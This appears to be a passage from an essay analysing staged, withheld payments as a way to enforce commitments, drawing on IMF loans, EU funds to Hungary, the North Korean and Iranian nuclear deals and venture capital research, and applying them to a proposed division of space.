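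A custodian could adopt the rule used in the Iran nuclear agreement by withholding a tranche after any formal complaint unless the parties voted to release it. But one hostile party could then stop every release. The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after abandoning the agreement, and most of the Security Council refused to recognise the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant. The terms for a division of space should suspend the right to complain for any party that has stopped keeping its own commitments.

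### Staged venture capital

Venture capitalists usually fund young companies in rounds. A founder must show progress to get the next round, such as a working product or the company's first customers. The withheld money may be most of what the company needs to survive, so the founder often has far more at stake than a government facing the loss of an IMF tranche.

*Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (Gompers, 1995) examined a random sample of 794 companies backed by venture capital. Investors monitored more often in industries where companies owned fewer tangible assets, spent more on research, or had a high market value relative to their accounting value. In all three cases, investors find it harder to see how well the founder is using the money and would recover less if the company failed. The pattern is consistent with Neher's theory, in which collateral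 protects investors who have already paid.

The contracts often state what the founder must achieve. Kaplan and Strömberg's *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (2003) studied 213 investments in 119 companies by 14 venture capital firms. Future funding, voting rights and shares of the profits often depended on observable measures of performance, including non-financial ones such as regulatory approval of a product. Investors took full control if a company did badly, and the founder kept or regained more control as it did better. Kaplan and Strömberg (2002) found that contracts contained more contingencies for the entrepreneur when the investment carried greater risk from within the company.

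These studies show how experienced investors choose to protect themselves, but not how founders would have behaved if they had received all the money up front. Staging would be worthwhile even if every founder were honest. Suppose an investor backs ten companies that each need $10 million, and three prove hopeless after the first $2 million. Ending funding for those three at that point saves $24 million. The reader who proposed tenfold steps hoped for a similar benefit in space.

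Investors also have remedies that a custodian may lack. They can replace a founder, sell the company's equipment or enforce the contract in court. Part of the success of staged investment may therefore come from these powers rather than from the staging.

### Comparing the incentives

The table compares the cases. Its judgments are rough because nobody can observe what a government or founder would have gained from a breach.

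| Case | Withheld part compared with the gain from breach | How visible was a breach? | Did the withholder want to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF loans | Large for a country in crisis, often smaller for its leaders | Results were visible, but bad luck could look like bad conduct | Often, especially to allies |
| Hungary under Orbán | Large for the country, probably small for its leaders | New laws were easy to see, their application less so | At times, when it needed Hungary's vote |
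| North Korea | Valuable reactors, but late and doubtful | Clear for plutonium, poor for enrichment | Reluctantly |
| Iran, 2016–2018 | Large while sanctions relief lasted | Clear at declared sites | Yes at first, but not the United States after the change of president |
| Venture capital | Often the company's survival | Partly visible, so investors checked often | Only if the company seemed likely to succeed |

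The size of the withheld part alone does not predict the outcome very well. Hungary's leaders gave up billions that would mostly have benefited other people. Anyone assessing a division of space should therefore ask who within each party would benefit from a new tranche. Releasing part of each tranche directly to residents could give them a reason to press their rulers to comply, but this would work only if the rulers could not confiscate that part or ignore the pressure.

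The visibility of compliance seems to have mattered more consistently. North Korea and Iran respected the limits that inspectors could check on site, at least while the two countries were receiving or expecting benefits. Where the evidence was ambiguous, as with Hungary's judicial reforms or a missed IMF target, the withholder could pay a recipient that had not really complied.

The withholder's wishes can weaken the incentive in two opposite ways. A withholder eager to release the tranches forgives breaches, which lowers q. A reluctant one looks for reasons not to release them to faithful recipients, which lowers p, the recipient's confidence in delivery. Suppose the promised tranches are worth 100 units and W is zero. An eager withholder that always rewards faithful recipients but punishes only half of all breaches can deter a gain from breach of up to 50 units. The limit is the same for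 a reluctant withholder that punishes every breach but rewards faithful recipients only half the time. A withholder that gets both right 90% of the time can deter a gain of up to 0.9 × 90, or 81 units.

Venture capitalists come closest to this middle position, because they lose money both by funding a bad company and by abandoning a good one. The EU and the United States had other interests, such as supporting Ukraine or putting pressure on Iran's allies, and elections could change how much those interests counted. In a division of space, the parties voting on a release would be one another's rivals and trading partners, so they would often have similar reasons to approve it too readily or not at all.
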